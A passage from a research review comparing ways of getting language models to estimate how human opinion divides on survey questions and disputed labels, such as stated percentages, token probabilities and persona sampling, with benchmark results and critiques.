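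*Calibration* here means that stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. For example, about 70 percent of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Even in this early work, calibration depended on the format of the request. Jhang (2026) recounts in *Hearsay or Fact?* that GPT-4 was better calibrated on two sets of questions when it gave four candidate answers with probabilities instead of one, but worse on a third.

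Good calibration on factual questions doesn't show that a model can report opinion accurately. A confidence of 70 percent in "Paris" is the model's estimate of its chance of being right, while a share of 70 percent for "a great deal" is its estimate of how many people hold that view. A model could be 95 percent sure that "a great deal" is the public's most popular answer and also correctly put its share at 40 percent.

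Calibration is also measured as an average over many questions. A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly and always states 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In opinion research, if 80 percent of people support the policy in half the questions and 40 percent support it in the rest, a model that always states 60 percent is right on average but useless, because it is 20 points off on every question.

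### Verbalized Sampling

A related method is to ask the model for several replies and a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes this mainly for open-ended tasks such as writing jokes, where tuned models keep returning the same joke. A typical prompt asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities.

The paper traces the repetition to *typicality bias*, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. It describes the score a rater gives to reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as

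$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the base model and $\epsilon$ is noise. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters favour typical text even at equal quality. To estimate it, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies with equal ratings for correctness and compared their ratings for helpfulness. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models.

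Training on such ratings leads, in theory, to

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the base model. When several replies are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and only the power $\gamma$ matters. If the base model's shares are 40/30/20/10, a $\gamma$ of 2 turns them into about 53/30/13/3. With $\alpha=0.57$ and, for illustration, $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7 and the first reply gets about 87 percent. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$.

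On this account, the tuned model still tends to give its most typical reply when asked for a distribution, but that reply now contains several different jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting in creative writing. The estimates of $\alpha$ are not conclusive, because two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more typical one may be more helpful. The estimates also come from ratings of ordinary replies to users, not of survey answers.

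In Verbalized Sampling the model invents the candidates, and five jokes can't cover every possible joke, whereas a survey gives the model a complete set of options whose shares have to add up to 100. *Verbalized Sampling* also has a different aim, which is to recover the variety of the base model. Jhang notes that its check on the probabilities compares them with how often each answer, such as the name of a US state, occurs in a body of text. How often a view appears in text can differ from how many people hold it. A model that gave every option in the income question 25 percent would be as diverse as possible but would still misstate the public's answers.

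### Round numbers and flat shares

Models tend to state round numbers. Jhang cites research by Xiong and colleagues in which most stated confidence values were multiples of 5. If models round opinion shares the same way, the added error is small. Rounding four shares to the nearest 5 percent moves each by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.05 to the total variation distance (TV) and about half that on average.

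Rounding does more harm where small shares matter. In an example question from Meister and colleagues, 1 percent of people in Pakistan call drinking alcohol morally acceptable, 95 percent call it unacceptable, and the other two options get 2 percent each. Rounding to the nearest 5 percent turns every share except the 95 percent into zero, which makes the KL divergence from the human shares infinite. Rounding can also hide a real difference of 3 points between two groups. In a list of 300 airports, a model that used only multiples of 5 could give a nonzero share to at most 20.

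Xiong and colleagues also found that most of the confidence levels models stated were between 80 and 100 percent. Stated opinion shares seem to err in the opposite direction, since the distributions models stated in *Speak vs. Know* were slightly flatter than the human distributions. A correction fitted to either confidence levels or opinion shares could therefore make the other less accurate.

A model may state nearly equal percentages because it believes the public is divided or because it doesn't know. Suppose it considers an 80/20 and a 20/80 split equally likely on a yes-or-no question. If it states 50/50, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.30 either way. If it guesses one of the two splits, the TV is 0 or 0.60, which also averages 0.30, but the expected squared distance is twice as large as for 50/50. So 50/50 is a sensible answer for an uncertain model, even though it is sure to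 be wrong. Asking for a range for each share, or for several possible distributions with a weight on each, would help distinguish uncertainty from a belief that the public is divided.

### Wording and example distributions

The form of the request can change a stated probability even when the question stays the same. Jhang asked models how likely a statement was, before and after showing them a sentence that made it more or less likely. The 15 setups included recent models such as GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model gave either a single probability or five possible probabilities with weights, which a program used to compute a weighted average.

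Asking for five reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in every setup, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most setups it also made the stated probabilities respond less to the new sentence, by as much as 13.7 points. The experiment had no human probabilities for comparison, so it can't show which format is more accurate. The results are a good reason to test more than one format when asking for opinion shares, but they don't show how much those shares would change, because the experiment asked about the chance that one statement is true.

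*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* compared the effects of changing the prompt and changing the model. Changing prompt details such as the traveller's profile, the context or the season gave JS divergences of 0.13 to 0.33 between the stated distributions. Switching between Llama models of different sizes gave 0.36 to 0.50. This supports the paper's conclusion that the choice of model matters more than the prompt, at least for travel. But a student and a retiree may prefer different destinations, so a good model should show some divergence when the traveller's profile changes.

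If the prompt includes example distributions, the model can copy them instead of estimating. OpinionQA contains many near-duplicate questions, so a model shown the answer shares for one could repeat them for another. To prevent this, Meister and colleagues found the ten most similar questions and kept the five with the most distinct answer shares. With these examples, the total variation distance between Claude 3 Opus's stated percentages and the survey results on OpinionQA fell from 0.238 to 0.146, but GPT-4's hardly changed (0.181 to 0.179).

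An example meant only to show the format could also bias the percentages. A model may copy a sample reply that gives C 45 percent, just as Llama 2 70B seemed to copy the letter from "Answer: C". Using placeholders instead of numbers in the example is an easy precaution.

### Published polls and unfamiliar publics

A model may state accurate percentages because it remembers a published poll. This is fine if the researcher wants to know what the poll found, but it overstates how accurate the model would be on a new survey.

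Pham and colleagues provide some evidence on whether models repeat published percentages from memory. They tested six open models on 2,203 questions from Pew's older Global Attitudes surveys and on 200 questions that Pew and the polling company YouGov released in 2025. The average error of stated percentages, measured by JS divergence, rose from 0.24 on the older questions to 0.36 on the newer ones. Recall could explain the difference, but the newer questions also covered unusual subjects such as cuisine and music. The error rose by similar amounts for token probabilities (from 0.29 to 0.39) and repeated sampling (from 0.25 to 0.36). If models had mainly been repeating published percentages, one would expect a much larger rise for stated percentages than for the other two methods. A cleaner test would use one question that a survey repeats every year, and compare years before and after the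 end of the model's training data.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a similar difference for THESEUS, a system that simulates individual respondents. THESEUS was about 2 points off on two questions that pollsters ask constantly, approval of President Trump and which party people would vote for in Congress. It was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions, and giving it live news didn't help. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Simulated respondents may also be inaccurate for different reasons than stated percentages are.

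The accuracy of stated percentages depends on the model's familiarity with the subject as well as on the date. Meister and colleagues asked models how likely Democrats, Republicans, men and women were to read particular books. When the prompt gave only a persona, all five models' percentages were further from the human answers than an equal split among the options. Part of the error came from stereotyping Democrats as readers. Across the models, simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a book 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for real Democrats.

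However, the book results look worse than they are, because the human shares for each group and book come from only about 18 people. By Rennard and Xypolopoulos's formula for sampling error, even a group's true distribution would have a TV of roughly 0.15 from the shares in a sample that small. The models scored between 0.239 and 0.297, but any method had little room to improve on the 0.223 that equal shares scored.

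### Adding survey evidence

*Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* (Pham et al., Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) argues that existing methods are unstable and that stated percentages drift towards plausible-looking numbers. Its proposed remedy, Evi-DA, still ends with the model stating percentages in JSON, but gives the model more to base them on.

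For each new question, a program retrieves up to ten related questions from the World Values Survey, along with the percentage of the country's respondents who chose each option. Each of these options also comes with a profile that rates the people who chose it low, medium or high on eight values, such as autonomy and equality. The model first predicts a profile for each option of the new question and then states the percentages. The full version also trains the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct profiles, accurate percentages and valid JSON.

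The table shows the average JS divergence for the six models on the 2025 questions.

| What the model uses | JS divergence |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.36 |
| Survey evidence, no value profiles | 0.34 |
| Value profiles, no survey evidence | 0.44 |
| Both, without extra training | 0.24 |
| Both, with extra training | 0.23 |

Pham and colleagues report an average of 0.40 for the version without profiles, but the six scores they list average 0.34. By that average, survey data alone helps little, and profiles alone make the results worse. Most of the gain comes from combining the two. Training improved the average only slightly and made two of the smaller models worse.

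Evi-DA has an advantage over plain stated percentages because it is given real survey results from the same country. Modular Pluralism, which averages the distributions stated by several agents with different profiles, is a fairer comparison on the older questions. It scored 0.18, the same as Evi-DA without training.

The method also did not remove the difference in error between countries. With Qwen3-32B, training reduced the error from 0.23 to 0.12 for the United States and from 0.43 to 0.31 for Vietnam, so the gap only narrowed from 0.20 to 0.19. These scores measure distance from the survey, so they don't show whether the stated percentages became less sensitive to wording, which was part of the problem Pham and colleagues set out to solve. Their closest test of this varied the number of retrieved questions and the program that selects them, and neither change made much difference to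 the error.

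## Survey evidence that models describe opinion better than they sample it

Surveys allow a direct comparison of the methods, because a model can answer the same questions by each method and the survey shows what share of people chose each answer. In most comparisons, the model's stated percentages come closest to the human shares. They are much closer than raw token probabilities or pooled personas, and closer by a smaller margin than a sequence of answers generated in one call. In a few tests, stated percentages have no advantage.

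### Three datasets and five models

Meister and colleagues compared the methods on five instruction-tuned models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They presented their benchmark at the NAACL conference on computational linguistics in April 2025.

They used three datasets. For their 100 OpinionQA questions, the models had to match the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black Americans and White Americans. From GlobalOpinionQA they took the 100 questions on which countries differed most. They kept only 19 of the 138 countries, because the others had too few questions to supply examples for few-shot steering.

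They made the third dataset, NYT Book Opinions, themselves. It covers 235 books from *The New York Times*'s lists of the best books of the past two decades. They paid 346 people to read short summaries of 26 books each and rate how likely they were to read each book on a four-point scale. They wanted to cover tastes that only indirectly reflect politics or culture. Ratings still differed somewhat by party. Republicans gave higher ratings than Democrats to *Redeployment*, a book of stories by a former Marine who served in Iraq, and Democrats gave higher ratings to Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*.

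The table gives each model's total variation distance (TV) from the human answers, averaged over the three datasets and over persona and few-shot steering. Giving every option an equal share scores 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | One-call sequence | Token probabilities, scaled | Token probabilities, raw | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.273 | 0.550 | 21% |
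| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.296 | 0.455 | 9% |

Every model did best when it stated percentages. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend less than 0.01 on either side, so the only close result is for GPT-3.5, which scored 0.291 with stated percentages and 0.296 with temperature-scaled token probabilities. The 0.296 also overstates how well token probabilities work, because the researchers used the true answers to choose the temperature.

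### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

The last column of the table is the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*, the extra error when a model produces samples of a distribution instead of stating it. Meister and colleagues define it as

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{sequence}}}{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{stated}}}-1$$

where the bars mark averages over questions and groups. For Claude 3 Opus this is $0.325/0.226-1\approx0.44$, so its error is 44 percent larger when it writes 30 simulated answers than when it states percentages.

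A small gap doesn't mean that a model samples well, because the gap is measured relative to the error of the model's stated percentages. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap, but its sequences have only slightly less error than those of Claude 3 Opus (0.318 against 0.325). Its gap is small because its stated percentages are the least accurate of the five models'. If sampling adds 0.10 to the error of two models, the gap is 50 percent for a model whose stated percentages have an error of 0.20 and 100 percent for one whose error is 0.10, so the better-informed model gets the worse score.

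Some of the gap is also ordinary sampling error. Suppose Claude 3 Opus drew 30 independent answers from the percentages it states. A perfect sampler has an average TV of 0.115 with 30 answers. If the two errors combine as independent errors usually do, the total is about $\sqrt{0.226^2+0.115^2}\approx0.25$, which alone would produce a gap of 12 percent. The same rough calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 8 percent, nearly all of its measured gap. Sampling may therefore add almost no error for GPT-3.5 beyond the noise expected from 30 answers, while it clearly adds more for Claude 3 Opus.

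However, the formula uses the easiest form of sampling, in which the model sees its earlier answers and can balance them. Replacing GPT-4's sequence with its raw token probabilities gives a gap of $0.550/0.229-1$, or 140 percent. Separate calls should produce roughly the same gap if the model answers with a letter straight away.

### Results by dataset and steering

The averages conceal large differences between datasets. The next table shows GPT-4's scores when the prompt named a group but gave no example results.

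| Dataset | Equal shares | Stated percentages | One-call sequence | Token probabilities, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT Book Opinions | 0.223 | 0.248 | 0.264 | 0.682 |
| OpinionQA | 0.381 | 0.181 | 0.238 | 0.507 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.486 | 0.319 | 0.378 | 0.508 |

Stated percentages improve on raw token probabilities by 0.43 for the books but only by 0.19 for GlobalOpinionQA. Equal shares have a low score on the books, which shows that each group was divided about most of them, so a reading that puts everything on one option does badly there. On the GlobalOpinionQA questions, opinion differs more between countries than within them. For example, nearly everyone in Pakistan calls drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, while 67 percent in Japan call it acceptable. A one-sided reading is less wrong on such a question, as long as it picks the right side.

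The objection that contentious questions exaggerate the failure of token probabilities is partly right. Averaged over both kinds of steering, the raw token probabilities of all three models did slightly better than equal shares on GlobalOpinionQA (0.442 to 0.484, against 0.486). They did worse than equal shares overall because of the other two datasets. But stated percentages did better than raw token probabilities on every dataset, so the choice of questions affects only the size of their advantage.

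Steering the model by naming a group in the prompt matters more than the choice of questions. When the prompt named no group, the stated percentages on OpinionQA had a TV between 0.394 and 0.452, worse than equal shares for all five models. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 did slightly better with a sequence. Naming a group cut the TV of GPT-4's stated percentages from 0.400 to 0.181. If the prompt doesn't say whose answers to describe, the model may give its own leaning as percentages, which would explain why they fit the public so badly. The advantage of stated percentages therefore depends on naming the group to describe.

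### What the book ratings show about memorized polls

A model may have memorized Pew's published results, but it couldn't have read the book ratings, which the researchers collected for the benchmark.

When the prompt named a group, four of the five models still did better on the book data with stated percentages than with a sequence. Claude 3 Opus had the largest difference, scoring 0.285 with percentages and 0.483 with a sequence (lower is better). GPT-3.5 was the exception, scoring 0.239 with percentages and 0.226 with a sequence. Memorized polls therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two methods. The tests that state the target in the prompt support the same conclusion, since the model doesn't have to recall it.

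The results for books give less reason to trust the accuracy of the stated percentages. With only a group's name in the prompt, no model beat a guess of equal shares for every answer. With five example distributions from other books, four of the five models beat it only narrowly (0.207 to 0.221, against 0.223 for equal shares). The small samples of raters left little room to do better, but the models' large advantage over equal shares on OpinionQA may depend on how much has been written about American political opinion, including the polls themselves.

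The books also inflate the gap for one model, Claude 3 Opus. Without them, its gap falls from 44 to 31 percent, with average scores of 0.217 for stated percentages and 0.283 for sequences.

### People guessing the same distributions

Meister and colleagues also had people do the task. They recruited 246 crowd workers for OpinionQA and 374 for the books, showed them the same kinds of prompt as the models and collected four estimates for each question. They left out GlobalOpinionQA because their mostly Western workers would have known too little about other countries.

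The human estimates had a mean TV of 0.250. On the same two datasets, GPT-4 scored 0.204 with stated percentages and 0.237 with a sequence. Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku scored between 0.219 and 0.235 with stated percentages, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.259.

The human score of 0.250 may slightly overstate how well one person guesses. Guessers who belonged to the group and those who didn't were also scored separately, and those two scores average about 0.28. This suggests that the 0.250 comes from averaging the four estimates for each question before measuring the distance. If so, GPT-4's percentages beat the average of four people's estimates, and they would beat a typical single guesser by more.

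Belonging to the group made no significant difference to the workers' scores. On OpinionQA, with no examples in the prompt, members scored 0.297 and non-members 0.322, while on the book questions non-members did slightly better. Like the models, the workers overestimated how keen Democrats are to read, but by less.

Meister and colleagues are not impressed that the models beat crowd workers. Earlier research found that people are poor at predicting the other party's opinions, and crowd workers' guesses are no substitute for a survey. The result shows that stated percentages contain real information about groups, but doing better than those guesses is a low standard.

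### One estimate against a hundred personas

The one-call sequence is rare in practice. Survey simulations usually pool one answer from each of many personas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compares this method with a single request for percentages. The researchers chose 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales by a rule fixed in advance, without selecting for disagreement between groups.

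GPT-4o's stated percentages had a mean total variation distance of 0.22 from the survey, while its pooled answers from 100 personas had a mean distance of 0.46, a knowledge-to-simulation gap of 109 percent. Sampling error explains little of this gap, because a perfect sampler giving 100 answers to a five-option question would have a mean distance of at most about 0.08. A differently worded request for percentages, taken from *Verbalized Sampling*, gave a distance of 0.23, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt.

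The wrong mix of personas can't account for the difference, because personas that matched the real respondents to each question did no better (0.484).

The advantage of stated percentages does not seem to be limited to questions the model knows well. The researchers took the 25 questions for which GPT-4o's stated percentages were worst, and the stated percentages still did better, scoring 0.339 to the pooled personas' 0.494 (lower is better). This is a strict test, because selecting questions by one method's errors puts that method at a disadvantage.

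Across all 100 questions, the errors of the two methods had a correlation of almost exactly zero. The study takes this as a sign that sampling doesn't fail for lack of knowledge. A correlation near zero is to be expected if every persona gives the same answer, because the TV for sampling is then 1 minus the share of people who chose that answer. For a model that always answers A, it would be 0.60 on the income question, whether or not the model knows how the other 60 percent divide, and 0.20 on a question where 80 percent of people choose A. If the model picks the most popular answer, the error therefore mostly reflects how divided the public is.

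Pooled personas are therefore easy to beat when the public is divided. A better test compares stated percentages with a sampling method that produces varied answers, such as Prompt-Perturbed Argyle (PPA), which changes the option order and wording between personas. The table gives the mean TV for GPT-4o and three small open models on the 100 five-point questions and on 24 Pew questions with two to four options.

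| Model | Questions | Pooled personas | PPA | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0.436 | 0.276 | 0.293 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 0.525 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 0.465 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.254 | 0.232 | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 0.299 | 0.265 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24 | 0.362 | 0.243 | 0.202 |

Stated percentages beat ordinary pooling in every row. Their lead over PPA is a quarter to three quarters smaller, except for Llama on the five-point questions, where they have no lead. The small models also failed to return usable percentages for some of the five-point questions, so Llama's average covers 96 of the 100 and Qwen2.5's only 82. If the missing questions were harder, the scores for stated percentages are a little too good.

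The advantage of stated percentages is therefore probably smaller than a halving of the error. When the other method produces some variety, as with GPT-4's one-call sequence or with PPA on the 24 questions, stated percentages usually reduce the error by about a fifth.

### SimBench

SIMBENCH extends the evidence to more models and more kinds of questions. Hu and colleagues tested how well 45 models predict the answers of a whole participant pool in 7,167 cases and of narrower groups in another 6,343. The material includes opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, choices between gambles and quiz questions.

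Before comparing models, they tested both stated percentages and token probabilities on instruction-tuned models. Stated percentages did substantially and consistently better, so they used them for those models and used token probabilities for base models. This gives each type of model a method that suits it, but any difference in score between a base model and its tuned version also reflects the difference in method.

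Their score is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for equal shares. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, reached 15.9. We can put the other benchmark's results on the same scale by dividing each average TV by that of equal shares. GPT-4 would then score about 37 with stated percentages, 23 with a one-call sequence and −52 with raw token probabilities. On the two datasets that people also attempted, the human guessers would score 17 and GPT-4 32. The benchmarks use different questions, so we can't rank GPT-4 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from these figures, but they suggest that stated percentages get a bit over a third of the way from equal shares to the human answers.

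SIMBENCH results fit the idea that stating percentages mainly tests a model's knowledge. Across eight models, SIMBENCH scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on a test of competition mathematics. More reasoning before the answer hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, and o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with a higher reasoning setting.

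Accuracy also depends on the subject and the group. Models did best on ordinary opinion questions and worse on choices between gambles. On questionnaires about Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy beliefs, even the top models often did worse than a guess that gives every answer an equal share. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models less likely to attribute such views to people. Asking about a specific group instead of the whole population lowered the score by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and by 1.2 points for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so these drops are probably larger than usual.

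### Correcting the answers with survey data

If a model's errors follow a regular pattern, a researcher with some real survey results can learn the pattern and correct for it. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15 models in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. They measured the models' opinions in three ways: averaging the percentages stated in three replies, sampling five answers at a temperature of 0.7, and collecting five answers with the prompt paraphrased each time.

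The correction is a regression that predicts the human share of an option from the model's share. Suppose a model gives four options 60, 20, 20 and 0 percent, and people gave them 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent. This question adds four pairs to the training data: 60 and 25, 20 and 50, 20 and 10, and 0 and 15. After training on many such pairs, the regression adjusts the model's shares on new questions, and the adjusted shares are rescaled to sum to 100 percent.

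On the income question, a regression that had learned the line

$$\text{human share}=0.2+0.2\times\text{model share}$$

would turn the token probabilities 94/4/1/1 into about 39/21/20/20 and cut their TV from 0.54 to 0.10. Like temperature scaling, it can't separate C from D.

The table shows the alignment score from Santurkar and colleagues, here out of 100, averaged over the strongest model in each of five families. The prompts named a demographic group, and each cell gives the score before and after correction.

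| Dataset | Stated percentages | Five repeated answers | Five paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor (attitudes to science) | 84.0 → 88.3 | 64.0 → 84.6 | 66.5 → 84.3 |
| OpinionQA | 83.4 → 86.5 | 72.7 → 89.4 | 75.7 → 89.5 |
| World Values Survey | 75.9 → 83.9 | 55.4 → 80.2 | 57.0 → 80.6 |
| Average | 81.1 → 86.2 | 64.0 → 84.7 | 66.4 → 84.8 |

Before correction, stated percentages score about 15 to 17 points higher than sampled answers. Some of that gap comes from the small number of samples. With only five answers, even a perfect sampler would score about 85 on the income question, while a perfect set of stated percentages would score 100. But the sampled answers scored far below 85, so the small sample can't be the main reason for the gap.

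After correction, the lead almost disappears, and on OpinionQA it reverses. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that the choice of model and method matters less once a researcher has some human data, and find that one to ten example distributions are usually enough.

Their own figures suggest that part of this arises because the regression learned to ignore the model's answer and give every option about the same share. On the World Values Survey, with prompts that named no group, nine of the 15 corrected scores are exactly 80.3, across four different models and all three methods. For high, middle and low earners, the corrected percentages of Claude, Llama and Mistral also have identical scores. Equal shares can score well on this measure, and a regression can learn to predict them from very few examples. In such cases the methods agree after correction because the correction has removed most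 of what they measured.

The reversal on OpinionQA is also weak evidence. The study covers 92 questions, 38 of them from OpinionQA, and reserves about a tenth for testing, so a three-point difference depends on a few questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's uncorrected stated percentages have the highest OpinionQA score of any model, at 91.9.

Token probabilities did better in a smaller test with four Llama models than they did elsewhere. Once corrected, they gave the best match in 10 of 24 settings, so raw token probabilities may contain useful information about opinion even when the shares they give are badly wrong.

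The study also found that naming a group hardly changed the accuracy of stated percentages (80.1 without a group and 81.1 with one). In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, however, naming a group halved GPT-4's error on OpinionQA. Their OpinionQA questions came from a set chosen for disagreement between groups, so naming the group helped more. The two studies' prompts without a group may also have differed in how clearly they asked for the public's answers.

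### Exceptions and newer models

In the clearest exception, a study by Pham and colleagues, six open models did about equally well with stated percentages and repeated sampling, on both older and newer questions. It isn't clear why. The study's very large samples had almost no random error, but random error in the other studies was too small to explain the gaps they found. The use of open models can't be the whole reason either, because the small Llama and Qwen models did show a gap when they answered as personas.

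The gap also looks smaller in base models. *Emulate or Estimate?* found that with the base model Qwen3-14B, direct estimates were only slightly better than pooled answers on total variation distance and slightly worse on Wasserstein distance.

All the models in these survey comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026, and the gap may have narrowed, since GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4o at sampling from a distribution stated in the prompt. But that test requires no knowledge of people, so simulated survey answers could still be as one-sided as before. The poor results of GPT-6-sol with 640 personas don't settle whether the gap has narrowed, because the model answered at temperature 0.

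### Predicting populations and predicting individuals

The benchmarks above score a model on the shares of answers it produces for a population or group. Some researchers instead want the answer a particular person would give, and the best method for one task can be wrong for the other.

Suppose the public divides 40/30/20/10 on the income question and nothing is known about the individual respondents. A model that always answers A matches each person's answer 40 percent of the time, which is the best possible result. A model that draws its answers from the true shares matches a person only when both happen to choose the same option, and the chance of that is

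$$\sum_i p_i^2=0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.30$$

The first model predicts individuals better than the second, but its distribution has a TV of 0.60 from the public's, whereas the second matches the public's exactly. A persona that returns the same answer in every call may therefore be making a reasonable best guess about one person. The error arises when a researcher pools a hundred such guesses and treats them as a sample.

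Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods by simulating individual respondents to political surveys. Their advice against token probabilities agrees with the population studies. They also found high consistency when a large model writes one valid option, but this is useful mainly for predicting individuals, because a model can be perfectly consistent in this way and still give every similar persona the same answer.

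Percentages stated for each persona could in principle serve both purposes. The researcher would take the top answer as the best guess about that person, or have software draw from the percentages to simulate a population. How well this works depends on whether the model can state accurate percentages for a narrow combination of traits. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* used no personas for its population estimates, and the groups in the other benchmarks were as broad as "Democrats" or "women". A model could state accurate percentages for such groups with very little information about how opinion varies within them.

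## Evidence from moral dilemmas and disputed labels

Besides surveys, researchers can get divided human answers from *annotators*, people who label texts as offensive or harmless and often disagree. Studies of these labels have produced conflicting results on whether repeated sampling or stated percentages come closer to the share of annotators who chose each label. No study seems to compare the methods on the same moral dilemmas.

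### Offensive texts and GPT-3.5

Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, found the opposite of the usual survey result. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 101 texts from each of three datasets and compared its answers with the share of annotators who found each text abusive or offensive. For sampling, they told the model it was an expert annotator who considers multiple worldviews, and asked for a yes or no. They took ten answers per text at each of three temperatures. They averaged the token probabilities over ten calls because the values changed from call to call.

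The table gives each method's TV from the annotators' shares.

| | HS-Brexit | ConvAbuse | MD-Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators per text | 6 | 2–8 | 5 |
| Texts with full agreement | 69% | 86% | 42% |
| Stated percentages | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Repeated sampling, temperature near 0 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Repeated sampling, temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Repeated sampling, temperature 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
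| Token probabilities, any temperature | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The adjustments Pavlovic and Poesio tested made little difference, although they conclude that sampling and token probabilities can match people better "with simple parameter adjustments". Sampling already matched people much better than stated percentages did at a temperature near 0, where the model gives almost the same answer every time. Raising the temperature to 2 helped slightly on two datasets and hurt on the third. The results for token probabilities were the same at every temperature, probably because OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities as they were before the temperature was applied. Pavlovic and Poesio did not try temperature scaling.

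A better explanation is that the annotators often agreed. Pavlovic and Poesio attribute most of the gain to texts with full agreement. If everyone labels a text harmless, a model that answers "no" ten times has a total variation distance (TV) of 0, while one that states 80% "no" and 20% "yes" has a TV of 0.20.

On MD-Agreement, five annotators who disagree must split 4–1 or 3–2. If the 101 texts are typical of the dataset, a method that always gave the majority label would therefore score between 0.12 and 0.23, and sampling did no better. The stated percentages scored 0.36, about the same as guessing 50/50 every time. The same is true of HS-Brexit. So GPT-3.5's samples compared well mainly because its stated percentages were poor. It also stated the least accurate percentages of the five models that Meister and colleagues tested on surveys.

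Having few annotators also favours a model that always gives one answer. Suppose 80 percent of a large population would call a text harmless, but only two people label it. Both will say "harmless" 64 percent of the time, and they will disagree 32 percent of the time. A model that states the correct 80/20 split has an expected TV of 0.26 from their labels, while a model that always answers "harmless" has 0.20. With three annotators the two models are about equal, and with five, the model that states the correct percentages is closer to the labels, at 0.13 against 0.20. Most ConvAbuse texts had only two or three annotators, which Pavlovic and Poesio list as a limitation.

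### A larger comparison on disputed labels

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion as most of the survey studies. It compared stated percentages with repeated sampling in 120 settings, using models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One of its five datasets covers hate speech, three cover emotions in online posts, and one covers which chatbot replies people find more helpful. The prompts included the annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

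Stated percentages were closer than sampling to the share of annotators who chose each label in 92.5 percent of settings on randomly chosen texts, and in 98.3 percent on texts chosen for strong disagreement. But sampling was usually better at finding the majority label; stated percentages did better in only 28.3 percent of settings.

The sampling prompt explains part of this result. The researchers asked the model for the most likely human label and collected ten answers. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the majority label all ten times, producing a TV of at least 0.33 on the disputed texts, where at least a third of the annotators were in the minority. The experiment fairly tests a common way to label texts, but not whether a model can answer as a randomly chosen annotator.

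Even the stated percentages were inaccurate on the disputed texts. Their average TV ranged from 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and prompt. Guessing 50/50 every time would have done better, with a TV of at most 0.17, because no split was more uneven than two to one. This comparison is harsh because the models weren't told that the researchers had picked divided texts, but finding such texts is one of the main reasons to predict disagreement. ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human labels, scored 0.09 on the chatbot replies, compared with 0.18 for the best large model, but it did worse than the best large models on hate speech.

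The two studies conflict partly because they differ in how divided people were. On a yes-or-no question, stated percentages that are typically off by 0.20 are more accurate than assuming everyone gives the majority answer only when more than a fifth of people dissent. But Ni and colleagues' random texts included many on which people agreed, and stated percentages were still more accurate. Their newer models and more detailed prompts probably mattered too.

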